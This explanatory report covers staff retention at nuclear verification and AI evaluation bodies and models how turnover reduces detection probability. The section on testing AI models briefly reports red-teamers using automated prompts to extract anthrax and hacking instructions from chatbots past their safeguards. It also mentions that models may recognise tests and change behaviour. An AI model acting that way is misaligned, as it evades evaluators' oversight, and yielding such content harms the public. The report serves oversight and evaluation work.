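# Retaining specialist technical staff in verification and AI evaluation bodies

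## What inspectors and AI evaluators do, and why they are slow to replace

A verification body checks whether states or firms keep a commitment, using inspection, measurement and analysis. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Since 2023 several governments have founded counterparts for artificial intelligence. These AI evaluation bodies are separate from the companies that develop AI models, and they test the models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards.

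Verification and AI evaluation bodies rely on small groups of specialists, with a few hundred at the largest bodies. These specialists take months or years to train, and other employers want to hire them. Their departure matters because it may lower the detection probability, which is the chance that the body finds a violation or a dangerous property of a model when one exists.

### The bodies and their powers

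The IAEA was founded in 1957 and has 180 member states. Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, put its staff at about 2,500, but most of them do work other than checking nuclear material, such as promoting nuclear medicine or reactor safety. One department does the checks, which the Agency calls safeguards. The IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) put that department's staff at around 870, of whom about 275 regularly went into the field as inspectors. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 190 states.

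The IAEA's legal power comes from agreements that countries enter voluntarily but that then bind them, as Global Issues' *Monitoring Iran and promoting peaceful nuclear use* (2025) explained. A basic agreement covers the material a state has declared. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets the Agency look for undeclared material and activities. Under the protocol, inspectors can demand "complementary access", which is entry to a location within 24 hours and sometimes at two hours' notice. They used it 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

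Money is tight at the IAEA. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) set a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. The total is the same as in 2025, and the Agency calculated that the lack of a price adjustment amounted to a cut of 3.8% a year. The draft update for 2027 keeps the freeze, which displeased the G-77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries. The EU (2026) accepted the draft in May but warned that repeated real cuts would eventually affect the Agency's work, and said the Agency must remain able to recruit and retain good staff.

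The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does the equivalent work for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors monitored the destruction of member states' declared stockpiles until it ended in 2023, and they inspect chemical plants whose products could be used as weapons or to make them. The convention also allows a member to request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another member.

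The largest government body evaluating AI is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after their release. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million a year. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 put its total staff at roughly 100. The two counts are slightly inconsistent, since AISI also has policy and operations teams, but both make it much smaller than the IAEA's safeguards department. AISI has no regulatory power. Companies give it access by agreement, and its researchers do not learn how the companies train their top models.

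Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, also works through voluntary agreements. It gets about $10 million a year, a figure that Mint repeated in September 2026. At the exchange rate in the New York Times report, AISI's annual budget is nearly nine times as large. The European Union's AI Office has stronger legal powers behind it. It is part of the European Commission, which under the EU's AI Act can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and impose fines. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, a Californian organisation that measures how long and difficult a task an AI model can complete unaided, have no legal powers and depend on developers' goodwill for access to anything the public can't use.

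### One nuclear inspection

*A day in the life of a safeguards inspector* (Henriques, 2016) gives the timetable of a routine visit to an average nuclear power plant. The inspectors fly in the evening before, reach the plant at about nine and wait for an escort. They then spend fifteen minutes agreeing on the day's plan with the operator and the national safeguards authority.

The inspector next spends half an hour to an hour on the plant's books, checking whether the fuel it has bought, stored and used is consistent with the capacity at which it has been running. The arithmetic is simple, but only someone who has seen many such records will notice when plausible figures are odd for a reactor of that type and age.

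The inspectors spend an hour getting a body scan, a dosimeter and protective clothing, then have two to four hours in the reactor hall to check the seals on the reactor, the store of fresh fuel, the pond of spent fuel and the Agency's surveillance cameras. These checks vary a good deal in the skill they require, and seals require the least. An inspector used to cut off the old copper-and-brass seal and carry it to Vienna for examination. With the new type, which the Agency was piloting in 2022, the inspector photographs the seal in place and compares the picture with photographs taken the day it was installed. Most of the expertise is now built into the seal and its reader, so a newcomer can probably do this check nearly as well as a veteran.

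Inspecting a spent fuel pond takes more human judgement. The pond can hold thousands of fuel assemblies, and inspectors stand on a bridge above the water with a viewing device that picks up the blue glow of spent fuel. One inspector identifies the assemblies while another checks each against the operator's list. If something looks wrong, they can ask the operator to move an assembly for a second look. They must decide whether an image is unusual enough to justify delaying the plant's staff.

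In the afternoon the inspectors go back to the hall, move to another part of the plant, or continue with the records, depending on where they judge a problem would be if there were one. Environmental sampling requires the same judgement. An inspector wipes a ten-centimetre square of cotton across a surface to collect dust. The Agency's laboratories can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on the cloth, but only if the inspector wiped a surface where it was present.

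The whole visit takes four hours if it goes smoothly and up to ten if it does not. A full inventory check at a big facility can take ten inspectors one to two weeks. The IAEA Bulletin noted that members of such teams draw on the knowledge of colleagues who have visited the facility before.

In the last step, staff in Vienna decide how much it means that an inspector found every seal intact and every assembly in place. For states with an Additional Protocol, the Agency aims at a "broader conclusion", which Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* described as confirmation that declared material remains in peaceful use with no indication of undeclared material or activities. Staff reach it by weighing the state's own declarations together with inspection reports and other analysis. For 2025, the Agency drew this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating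 another 63, according to a June statement by the EU (2026). So for nearly half of these states, the Agency was not yet ready to conclude that there was nothing undeclared just because it had found no sign of it.

Instruments also cannot make up for missing visits. Inspectors have not been able to return to the Iranian sites that Israel and the United States bombed, and IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that satellite monitoring is no substitute for access on the ground (dpa-AFX, *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). The Agency has seen no sign of rebuilding at those sites, but it still cannot confirm that Iran has diverted no nuclear material.

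### One test of an AI model

The developer gives the institute access to a model before its public release, and the evaluators decide what to test for. AISI's areas include help with cyberattacks, the strength of a model's safeguards, and whether a model can carry out AI research or copy itself on its own. Evaluators make this choice much as inspectors choose where to look in a plant, but they have no treaty or facility list to narrow it, and they will not test for a danger that no one at the institute has thought of.

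The evaluators then run prepared tasks, and much of this work is scripted. AISI has built a software tool for running evaluations, called Inspect, and gives it away so that other researchers can run the same tests. One of AISI's cyber exercises is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The software can count how many steps the model completes, but it can't determine whether the model would have got further with better instructions or another attempt.

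Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. The New York Times report described a session at AISI in which four experts tried to extract instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. They first asked for the ingredients in various ways, and the chatbot refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The algorithm automated most of the work, but the experts had written it and had to recognise which approaches were making progress.

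The same group, a "red team" that simulates attacks, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If it had stopped after five, the safeguards would have looked sound. Every null result in this field is hard to interpret for the same reason. When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have tested it badly. The model may also have recognised the test and changed its behaviour, a possibility that AISI studies and that does not arise when inspecting a spent fuel pond. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator has to read the logs and know what an ordinary failure looks like.

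Finally, the institute reports to the developer, which tries to fix the weaknesses and reports back. The pace can be fast. AISI published its findings on Anthropic's model Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it in April 2026. Because developers fix the weaknesses evaluators find, a method that worked on one model may fail on the next. An AI evaluator's skill probably goes out of date sooner than a nuclear inspector's, so a written record of last year's attacks is a poorer replacement for the person who devised them.

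### Recruitment and training

In 2016, according to Henriques, the IAEA was receiving around 250 applications a year for inspector posts and hiring 15 to 25 people. The recruits were mostly physicists, chemists and engineers. Their training lasted five or six months and included tests, all before the Agency sent them to any facility. A more experienced inspector then supervised their first assignments, and each recruit had a mentor for the first year.

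The IAEA Bulletin's *Training the IAEA Inspectors* (2010) describes an earlier class of thirteen who took a three-month introductory course, with written and oral exams and a practice inspection at a working power plant. The trainees were already experienced, but one who had spent 20 years as a safety engineer at Indonesia's nuclear agency said that much of the material was new to him. Therese Renis, an experienced inspector who taught part of the course, said that inspectors are "always looking for signs or indications" of undeclared material, and acknowledged that a course cannot teach them everything.

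The delay reduces inspection time. About 280 inspectors spent over 14,600 days in the field in 2021, or some 52 days each. If a new inspector trains for six months, the post therefore loses around 26 field days, not counting the time it takes to fill the vacancy or the hours a senior colleague spends supervising.

Comparable figures for AI evaluators are scarce, and the public information covers pay and background more than training. AISI staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. The institute recruits from those companies, universities and the intelligence agencies, so its staff arrive with much of the skill they need. The leader of its red team was 25 in May 2026. Training time and a shortage of people who can do the work and will accept the salary may each make vacancies slow to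 fill, but the shortage is probably the greater constraint for AI evaluation bodies.

### Turnover, proficiency and kinds of departure

The turnover rate is the share of staff who leave in a year, for any reason. The IAEA hires 15 to 25 inspectors a year, so if the corps stays the same size, 15 to 25 also leave. That would be about 4 to 6% of the around 385 "designated" inspectors Henriques counted in 2016, a number that presumably includes people who seldom travel, or 5 to 9% of the 275 regular field inspectors in 2022. Because the figures come from different years, this gives only an order of magnitude.

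A turnover rate counts all leavers equally, so two bodies with the same turnover can have very different losses if one loses newcomers and the other loses veterans. Turnover should therefore be read alongside proficiency, which is how well a staff member detects anomalies as a fraction of what a fully experienced colleague achieves. Someone with a proficiency of 0.5 would find half the anomalies that a veteran would find in the same plant or test logs.

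Veterans differ from newcomers partly in their tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, such as what a normal plant or a normal test log looks like. A recruit can read the manual for a viewing device in an afternoon, but can learn how a particular pond looked two years ago only from the people who saw it then or from any notes they made.

Some people leave these jobs by choice, for better pay, for family reasons or because they have lost faith in the work, and they often give only a few weeks' notice. Others reach a service limit, a rule or practice that ends employment after a set number of years regardless of performance. At the IAEA and the OPCW the limit is usually seven years, though one of the inspectors Henriques interviewed had served for 16. A service limit gives managers years to prepare, but it removes the best staff along with the rest. Dismissal,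 including the abolition of posts in a political reorganisation, can remove a whole team at once and leave nobody to hand over to.

The fourth way is reassignment within the body, which turnover statistics miss because the person is still on the payroll. Hilario Munyaradzi inspected facilities for eight and a half years, then moved to training new inspectors, and had been doing that for five years when Henriques spoke to him. The field teams lost an experienced inspector, as they would have if he had resigned, but his successors could still learn from him in the classroom and ask him what he remembered of a plant.

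## How departures reduce the chance of detecting a violation

When a specialist leaves, the post may stand empty, the successor is less proficient at first, and experienced colleagues have to spend time training them. A simple model illustrates roughly how much each of these affects the chance of detecting a violation, but its inputs are assumptions, not measurements of real inspectors or evaluators.

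### Average proficiency

Suppose newcomers start with a proficiency of zero and each year close a constant share of the remaining gap to a fully experienced colleague. After t years their proficiency, as a fraction of that colleague's, is 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ is a time constant in years that is larger for jobs that take longer to learn. With τ = 2, a newcomer reaches 0.39 after one year, 0.63 after two and 0.92 after five. The two-year value is a guess. It is longer than the IAEA's initial course and year of mentoring combined, on the assumption that inspectors keep learning after both end.

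Suppose everyone is equally likely to leave, at a yearly rate q, and the body replaces each leaver at once. Each year, learning closes a share 1/τ of the average gap to full proficiency. Departures remove a share q of the proficiency staff already have, since newcomers arrive with none. Average proficiency settles where the gain equals the loss, at 1/(1 + qτ) of the full level.

With τ = 2, average proficiency is 0.83 at 10% turnover and 0.67 at 25%. The IAEA's hiring figures imply turnover of roughly 4 to 9%, which would give an average proficiency of 0.93 to 0.85. Average proficiency depends only on the product of q and τ, so halving the time it takes to learn the job raises it as much as halving turnover.

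The IAEA's recruits bring experience, so a starting proficiency of zero is too pessimistic. If they start at 0.5, the loss halves, and average proficiency is 0.92 at 10% turnover and 0.83 at 25%.

If everyone stays until a service limit of T years, average proficiency is instead 1 − (τ/T)(1 − e^(−T/τ)). A seven-year limit gives an average of 0.72, with annual turnover of 14%. If people left at random at the same rate, the average would be 0.78. The limit gives a lower average because it removes only the most experienced people, whereas random departures include many newcomers and leave some staff in place for 15 years or more. In practice people also leave before the limit, which lowers the average further.

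### Empty posts and training time

If annual turnover is q and a post takes v years to fill, the post is occupied for 1/q years on average and then empty for v, so the vacant share is qv/(1 + qv). When filling a post takes six months, 5% of posts are vacant at 10% turnover and 11% at 25%. When it takes a year, the shares rise to 9% and 20%.

Training also takes up veterans' time. Suppose each newcomer requires a total of three months of a fully experienced colleague's time for supervision, teaching and checking. At 10% turnover, that uses 2.5% of the staff's working time, and at 25% it uses just over 6%. This time is worth more than average staff time because it comes from the most proficient people.

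The table combines the three losses. Capacity is the detection work the staff do compared with what they would do if every post were filled by a fully experienced person with nobody to train.

| Pattern of departures | Average proficiency | Share of posts filled | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 0.91 | 98% | 0.87 |
| 10% a year | 0.83 | 95% | 0.77 |
| 25% a year | 0.67 | 89% | 0.54 |
| Seven-year limit, six-month gap | 0.72 | 93% | 0.64 |
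| Seven-year limit, successor ready | 0.72 | 100% | 0.69 |

Most of the lost capacity comes from staff who are still learning. At 10% turnover, they account for 0.17 of the 0.23 shortfall from maximum capacity. Managers who see vacancies as the main problem may therefore fill posts quickly and still lose much of their capacity.

Advance notice has some value. With random departures at 14% a year and a six-month gap, capacity would be 0.69, the same as under a seven-year limit with a successor ready on the day. A body that uses the notice to have a successor ready can make up for the veterans it loses to the limit, but a body that starts recruiting only when the post falls vacant loses its veterans and also leaves the post empty while it recruits.

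### From proficiency to detection probability

The chance of detection does not fall in direct proportion to capacity, because inspectors check only a sample of the items at a plant and need to find only one that is wrong. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) divides the detection probability into the probability of selecting at least one defective item and the probability of then identifying it as defective. A defective item is one from which somebody has taken nuclear material while overstating its contents in the records.

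The standard formula for sample size is n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), where n is the number of items to check, N is the number in the store, d is the number of defective items, and β is the chance the inspectorate will accept of missing every defective item. The formula is approximate, but Krieger and Burr showed in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that it gives at most three items more than the exact calculation in all cases relevant to safeguards.

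For a store of 100 items, 10 of them defective, and a detection target of 90% (β = 0.1), the formula gives a sample of 20.6 items, which rounds up to 21 (the exact calculation gives 20). The formula counts a defective item as found once the inspector has selected it. If the inspector recognises only a share s of the defective items examined, the chance of detection is approximately 1 − (1 − sn/N)^d. With s = 0.8 and 21 items checked, detection falls from about 90% to about 84%.

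So a fifth less skill lowers the chance of detection by only six percentage points in this example, because the sample is likely to contain more than one defective item and the inspector has several chances to find one. The inspector could make up the loss by checking 26 items instead of 21. With the proficiencies from the model for s, the chance of detection is 85% at 10% turnover and 78% at 25%. These figures assume that the body still sends someone to check all 21 items, which it may be unable to do with a ninth of its posts vacant.

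Checking more items cannot always make up for inexperience. If only one item in the store is defective, an inspector who recognises 80% of defects has at most an 80% chance of finding it, even after checking all 100 items. Inexperience therefore reduces the chance of detection most when the violation is in one place and hard to recognise. It matters less when the single violation is obvious, such as a completely empty container, which a newcomer would probably recognise as reliably as an experienced inspector.

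For many checks, the chance of identifying a defect depends on an instrument. Bevill and colleagues, three of whom worked at the IAEA, gave the Agency's rule for detecting overstated contents, which is that an item counts as defective if its measurement falls more than three standard deviations below the declared value. They calculated the probability of identification as 1 − Φ((3δ − f)/((1 − f)δ)), where f is the missing fraction of the item's material, δ is the instrument's relative error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that a random error stays below a certain size. With an error of 5%, an item missing a fifth of its material has an 89% chance of being identified, and an item missing a tenth has a 13% chance.

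That calculation does not include the inspector's skill. This is reasonable for weighing a sealed drum, where anyone who follows the procedure gets the same reading. But the detection probability the Agency calculates would stay the same if newcomers replaced all its veterans, so long as they took the same number of measurements. Any loss would be in work the formula leaves out, such as noticing odd records or deciding where to take a swab.

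### What instruments can make up for

The best figures in this literature on the effect of experience are for speed. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) compares three instruments for checking used reactor fuel under water. With the simplest, a handheld viewer that shows the fuel's blue glow, an experienced inspector takes three seconds per fuel assembly and an inexperienced one takes seven. With a digital camera version, an experienced inspector takes one minute and an inexperienced one takes two. The third instrument, which surrounds the assembly and builds up an image from its gamma radiation, takes seven minutes regardless of the inspector's experience.

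Their largest example was a pond with 2,500 assemblies, each containing 96 fuel pins and two kilograms of plutonium. A diverter who wanted eight kilograms, roughly enough for a bomb, could empty four assemblies or take one pin from each of 384. The viewer can detect a diversion only if all of an assembly's pins are missing, the camera if at least 30% are missing, and the gamma instrument if even one is. To have a 90% chance of detecting any of these diversions, inspectors would need 172 checks with the viewer, 543 with the camera and 379 with the gamma instrument.

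An experienced inspector would need 53 hours for these measurements, and an inexperienced inspector would need 62, about 17% longer. If the inexperienced inspector had to stop after 53 hours and made proportionally fewer checks with each instrument, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to about 85%. This loss is close to the one in the earlier example, although here the inexperienced inspector misses nothing and is only slower.

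These figures deserve caution. The times came from personal communication, and recent experience had shown that even an experienced inspector needs about two minutes with the camera, depending on the water and image quality. Krieger and colleagues also described both totals as unrealistic. They assumed that each instrument either always catches a given defect or never does, which rules out any difference in accuracy between inspectors.

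Even so, the comparison shows how technology can reduce the effect of losing staff. The gamma instrument removes the newcomer's disadvantage, but it accounts for about 44 of the 53 hours, and the operator has to lift every assembly into it. The handheld viewer is far quicker, but the inspector has to decide on the spot whether an object is spent fuel, and there is no recording for a colleague to examine later. The camera feeds a computer that analyses the image, so some of the expertise is in software, which remains when the inspector leaves.

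Written procedures help in the same way. If instruments and procedures make half the checks equally reliable no matter who does them, a staff with an average proficiency of 0.67 performs as if its average were 0.83. That would raise detection in the store of 100 items from 78% to 85%. But this benefit covers only violations that the designers of the instrument or procedure anticipated. Krieger and colleagues, for example, left out the case of a diverter who replaces fuel pins with dummies that give a similar signal.

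### What an average conceals

A body can have good average proficiency and still be weak at particular times and places. Suppose half the inspectors are veterans who recognise every defect and half are newcomers who recognise half of them. Their average proficiency is 0.75. In the store of 100 items, a veteran's visit has a 90% chance of detecting the diversion and a newcomer's visit has a 67% chance. A state that knew which inspector was coming could delay the diversion until a newcomer was due.

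The IAEA's own statistics account for this possibility with materials, though not with people. Bevill and colleagues assumed that the diverter chooses the mix of items that makes detection least likely, and they reported the chance of detection in that worst case. One example used synthetic but representative figures for a uranium enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders, of which inspectors measured 137. A diverter who took a fifth of the necessary material from depleted uranium and the rest from enriched uranium had only an 11.2% chance of being detected. By the same reasoning, a body should judge its staffing by its weakest teams, at least where the inspected party can find out which teams those are.

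The departure of a sole specialist can create such a weak point. If a body has 20 experts, each the only one who can operate a certain technique, losing one cuts headcount by 5% and barely changes average proficiency, but the body can no longer detect whatever only that technique reveals. At 10% annual turnover, with six months to fill the post, the technique is out of use for about 17 days a year on average. In practice, those days come together as a six-month gap after several years of full cover.

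A second specialist in the same technique reduces the average to less than one day a year if the two leave independently of each other, but often they may not. *Collective turnover* (Hancock, Allen and Soelberg, 2016) combined 159 studies of turnover in organisations and found a correlation of 0.35 between turnover and other personnel changes, such as transfers, discharges and other departures. For voluntary turnover, the correlation was 0.44. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no linear relationship.)

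Hancock and colleagues interpret this as contagion. When people see a colleague find a better job, they learn that such jobs exist, and those who stay have more work and fewer friends in the office. Alternatively, the same bad manager or low salary may drive several people out separately. Either way, a body cannot rely on two specialists leaving years apart. If a whole team leaves at once, nobody remains to train the successors, so the learning time in the model becomes longer while the team has no experienced staff.

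Repeated inspections can also miss a violation for the same reason. Three independent visits, each with a 50% chance of finding a violation, have an 87.5% chance of finding it at least once. But suppose that in 30% of cases the violators use a method of concealment that none of the inspectors has learned to recognise. If a single visit still has a 50% chance overall, three visits have only a 68% chance, and no number of further visits can raise it above 70%.

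Turnover can make such shared blind spots worse or better. Members of a new team who learned everything from one course are likely to miss the same things. A team that has worked together for ten years may also have stopped questioning the same assumptions, in which case a newcomer from a different background could help more than another veteran.

### Skills that go out of date

In the model so far, staff never lose what they have learned. This is a fair approximation for knowledge of an old reactor's layout, but a poor one for AI evaluation, where last year's methods may no longer work. If a share a of each person's proficiency goes out of date every year, long-serving staff level off at 1/(1 + aτ) instead of reaching 1, and the average for the whole staff becomes 1/(1 + (a + q)τ). Outdated skills therefore lower the average in the same way as extra turnover.

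If *a* is 0.25 per year, which is again a guess, and τ is still two years, a long-serving evaluator's proficiency levels off at 0.67. Average proficiency is 0.59 at 10% turnover and 0.50 at 25%, so the increase in turnover lowers it by 0.09, compared with 0.17 when skills last forever. A seven-year limit also does less damage, putting the average 19% below a long-serving evaluator's level instead of 28%.

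Recruits may also have newer knowledge than the people they replace. An engineer who has just left an AI company may know more about the latest training methods than an evaluator who left the industry three years ago. In the model, if recruits start at a proficiency of 0.67, where long-serving staff level off, turnover has no effect on average proficiency. If they start at 0.8, the average rises from 0.68 at 10% turnover to 0.70 at 25%.

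AISI, which recruits partly from AI companies, may be fairly close to this case. But even when recruits are up to date, work goes undone while posts are empty. With 25% annual turnover and a six-month gap before each post is filled, a body has 11% of its posts vacant on average. Speed of hiring probably matters more for AI evaluators than for nuclear inspectors, and length of service probably matters less.

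Some technical knowledge also goes out of date faster than the rest. A prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may be useless within months, but skill in interpreting a null result is likely to last longer, because it comes from having seen many tests go wrong. An evaluation body that lost all its long-serving staff could know the latest attacks and still be too quick to believe a reassuring result.

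### Evidence from other organisations

Evidence from other kinds of organisation can partly test the model. Researchers have studied how turnover relates to performance in hundreds of workplaces, and three meta-analyses combined the results in 2013. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) covered 48 samples and found an average correlation of −0.03, meaning that organisations with more turnover did slightly worse. According to an article in CFO, a correlation of this size explains about 0.1% of the variation in profits.

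That is a weak result, but profit is a poor comparison for detection because it also depends on prices, competitors and the economy. The correlation was −0.10 for customer service and −0.12 for quality and safety, which are closer to what an inspectorate does. It was −0.08 for managers. Even a correlation of −0.12 explains less than 2% of the variation.

The 2016 analysis by Hancock and colleagues combined the studies from all three meta-analyses and added newer ones. Combining them was useful because only 29 studies had appeared in all three, while more than 90 papers had appeared in just one. The overall correlation was −0.04. It was −0.03 for financial performance, −0.11 for efficiency, −0.22 for service quality and −0.23 for innovation. The pattern resembles that of 2013, with turnover doing more harm to the quality of the work than to financial results.

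These findings agree with the direction of the effect in the model but cannot confirm its size. The studies come largely from businesses such as shops, restaurants, banks and factories, where a bad month shows up in complaints or sales, whereas a violation that inspectors miss may go unnoticed for years. The correlations also don't establish whether turnover or poor performance came first, since people may leave an organisation because it is doing badly. Hancock and colleagues looked at this possibility and found that organisations with better earlier performance had lower turnover, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

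In another of the 2013 meta-analyses, Park and Shaw concluded that "lower turnover is always better", as quoted in The Psychologist. But the same article reported that the relationship they found between dismissals and performance did not differ from zero. It suggested that the benefit of losing unsuitable people might cancel out the cost of replacing them. If so, an organisation that stopped dismissing people would lower its turnover without performing any better.

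Some turnover may also help, because new staff are often cheaper and can bring ideas that a settled team lacks. If so, performance should peak at a moderate level of turnover, in an inverted U. Hancock and colleagues reported weak support for this in data from 35 studies, but the coefficient on the squared term was only 0.004, and it was positive. A positive squared term normally bends a curve upwards, so it fits better with harm that levels off at high turnover than with an inverted U. Their result for innovation also counts against the argument about new ideas, since higher turnover was associated with worse results for innovation than for other outcomes.

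The better argument for some turnover is that weaker performers may be more likely to leave. *Do Good or Poor Performers Leave* (1987), a meta-analysis of 24 studies and 7,717 people, found a correlation of −0.28 between performance and leaving. Results varied widely between studies, and much of that variation remained unexplained. Where the pattern holds, each departure removes less skill on average than it does in the model.

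Specialists who leave for other employers may be more proficient than their colleagues, because those employers will try to pick the best. At 25% turnover with skills that last, average proficiency is 0.71 if the leavers are a fifth less proficient than the staff as a whole, and 0.63 if they are a fifth more proficient.

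## What studies of inspectors find about experience and familiarity

In the model, staff become more proficient the longer they stay. Researchers have tested this assumption on real inspectors, using records of thousands of visits to factories and drug plants. In these studies, experience mostly helps, though probably less than in the model. Inspectors who keep returning to the same site may become less effective there.

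"Experience" can mean time in the job, knowledge of a technology, or familiarity with a particular site. An IAEA inspector in her seventh year may also know uranium enrichment well, perhaps from work she did before joining, and may have visited one plant six times. The Agency loses all three kinds of experience if she leaves, but only the use of what she knows about that plant if it moves her to plants in another country.

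### What inspection records leave out

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors worked for a large private firm that checked whether suppliers to multinational companies followed rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Most of the factories made clothes, accessories, electronics or toys. The auditors answered the same yes-or-no questions everywhere and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per visit between 2004 and 2009.

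Audit records contain only the violations an auditor noticed and chose to report. If one auditor records eight violations and another records six, the first may be better at the job or may have visited a factory with more violations. Experienced auditors will look better than they are if their firm sends them to the factories with the most violations, and worse if it sends them to the factories that hide violations best.

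To deal with this, Short and colleagues compared different visits to the same factory, which removes any constant difference between factories. The firm told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader, not by how difficult the factory was. They also checked their results by replacing each team's training and seniority with the average at its field office, and the results were not significantly different. They did not run that check for repeat visits.

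In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson faced the same problem with inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their data covered 14,162 inspections of 3,753 drug plants by 783 investigators from 1990 to 2003. They studied whether an inspection ended in "official action", the most serious of three grades, which can lead to a warning letter, a recall or the seizure of products. They allowed for fixed differences between the busiest investigators and between the most frequently inspected plants. The FDA also tries to vary which investigator visits which plant, which helps with the problem. The figures come from a conference draft that preceded their 2011 article.

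None of these adjustments can reveal a violation that everybody missed. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) therefore used product recalls, linking 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants to 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years. If a plant passes its inspection and then recalls products, either the investigator missed something or the plant got worse afterwards. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that a fall in violations may only mean that conditions have improved, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate. Recalls are an imperfect measure, though, since a conscientious company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on the market.

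Jonathan Feinstein took another approach in work on US nuclear plants and other workplaces published in 1989 and 1990, estimating violation and detection separately. One equation gives the chance that a site breaks a rule, and a second gives the chance that the inspector notices. The method needs something that affects detection but not violation, such as which inspector visited. According to Macher and colleagues, Feinstein found large differences between individual inspectors.

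### Years in the job and recent practice

Factory audit teams recorded more violations when their most senior member had been with the auditing firm longer, but each additional year added less than the one before. Short and colleagues' coefficients imply that a team whose most senior member has five years' service records about 20% more violations than one whose most senior member has a single year. The gain levels off at around nine years, but because the coefficients are rounded, the figure could be anywhere from seven to eleven.

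The model in the previous section assumed much steeper learning. It set starting proficiency at zero, so someone with five years' service would find more than twice as much as someone with one. Matching the 20% difference among factory auditors would require a starting proficiency of about 0.7. Average proficiency would then be 0.95 at 10% turnover and 0.90 at 25%, so turnover would lower it much less than the earlier table suggests.

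The 20% may be too low for nuclear inspectors or AI evaluators. Factory auditors work from a checklist, and a newcomer on a team with a veteran counts as part of an experienced team. Experienced inspectors may also notice minor faults and decide not to report them, whereas newcomers tend to report everything because they are less sure what matters. On the other hand, the comparison is partly between different people, so if the auditors who stay for many years were better from the start, some of the 20% reflects who stays rather than what they have learned.

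For the drug-plant investigators, recent practice mattered more than older experience. Macher and colleagues estimated that an investigator who had done ten inspections in the previous 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to find grounds for official action than one who had done five. With 15 inspections, the difference was 24 points. Inspections from the year before that had no positive effect, and their effect was negative when the analysis controlled for differences between plants. Macher and colleagues suggested that investigators forget.

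The size of these effects is hard to believe. Only 16% of the records in the medical device data involved official action, so a difference of 20 points would be enormous. The FDA may also give more inspections to the investigators it trusts with difficult plants. Adjusting for fixed differences between plants would not remove this bias if the FDA sent those investigators when a plant seemed to be getting worse. But if the direction of the effects is right, a body can lose proficiency when its inspectors do fewer inspections, even if none of them leave.

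Inspectors' experience predicted little in two other datasets. For food-safety inspections, the supplement to *How Scheduling Biases Quality Assessment* gives a correlation of −0.05 between an inspector's experience and the number of violations cited, without adjusting for which inspectors visit which establishments. The number cited was more strongly correlated, at 0.18, with the number of violations at the inspector's previous establishment. In the device plants, an investigator's experience at other sites had almost no relationship with later recalls.

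Ball and colleagues also ran a version of their analysis that compared each device investigator's own inspections over time. Each additional inspection elsewhere was associated with a risk of recall about 1% lower, as one would expect if investigators learn. However, the estimated effects of the calendar years changed sign in this version, which suggests that the model did not reliably separate an investigator's growing experience from the passage of time.

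### Training and technical knowledge

Specific training seems to help more than general education. The factory auditors took in-house courses in skills such as spotting a falsified payroll. Each additional course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations found per audit, so a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would find about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Having a graduate degree or training in a particular client's procedures made no significant difference.

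A body can teach a recruit this kind of knowledge faster than the recruit can build up years of service. Taking seven courses was associated with finding one extra violation on a base of 6.5, or about 15% more, which is nearly the difference between one year of service and five. The comparison is rough, because the firm may have offered the most training to its best auditors.

The results for drug plants are more confusing. Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to reach a finding that led to official action, which Macher and colleagues found unsurprising given the importance the FDA attaches to sterility. But investigators who had taken a course on inspections before product approval were 22 points less likely to reach such a finding, and those who had taken one on active ingredients were 33 points less likely.

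The two negative results could mean that the courses taught investigators which irregularities are harmless, which would make inspections more accurate while reducing the number of findings. The courses could also have made investigators too ready to accept a company's explanation, or the FDA could have sent them to different kinds of inspection once they qualified. The data cannot distinguish between these possibilities because nobody knows how many of the plants deserved official action.

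The differences between individual investigators were larger still. The strictest investigator was 44 percentage points more likely than the average one to make a finding that led to official action, even after Macher and colleagues accounted for the plant, the training and the experience they could measure. A verification body could therefore lose more when one exceptional inspector leaves than when several others do. Such differences also cause problems when staff change. Manufacturers and FDA investigators told the researchers that companies avoid improving their production processes because a new investigator may object to something the last one accepted.

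### Returning to the same site

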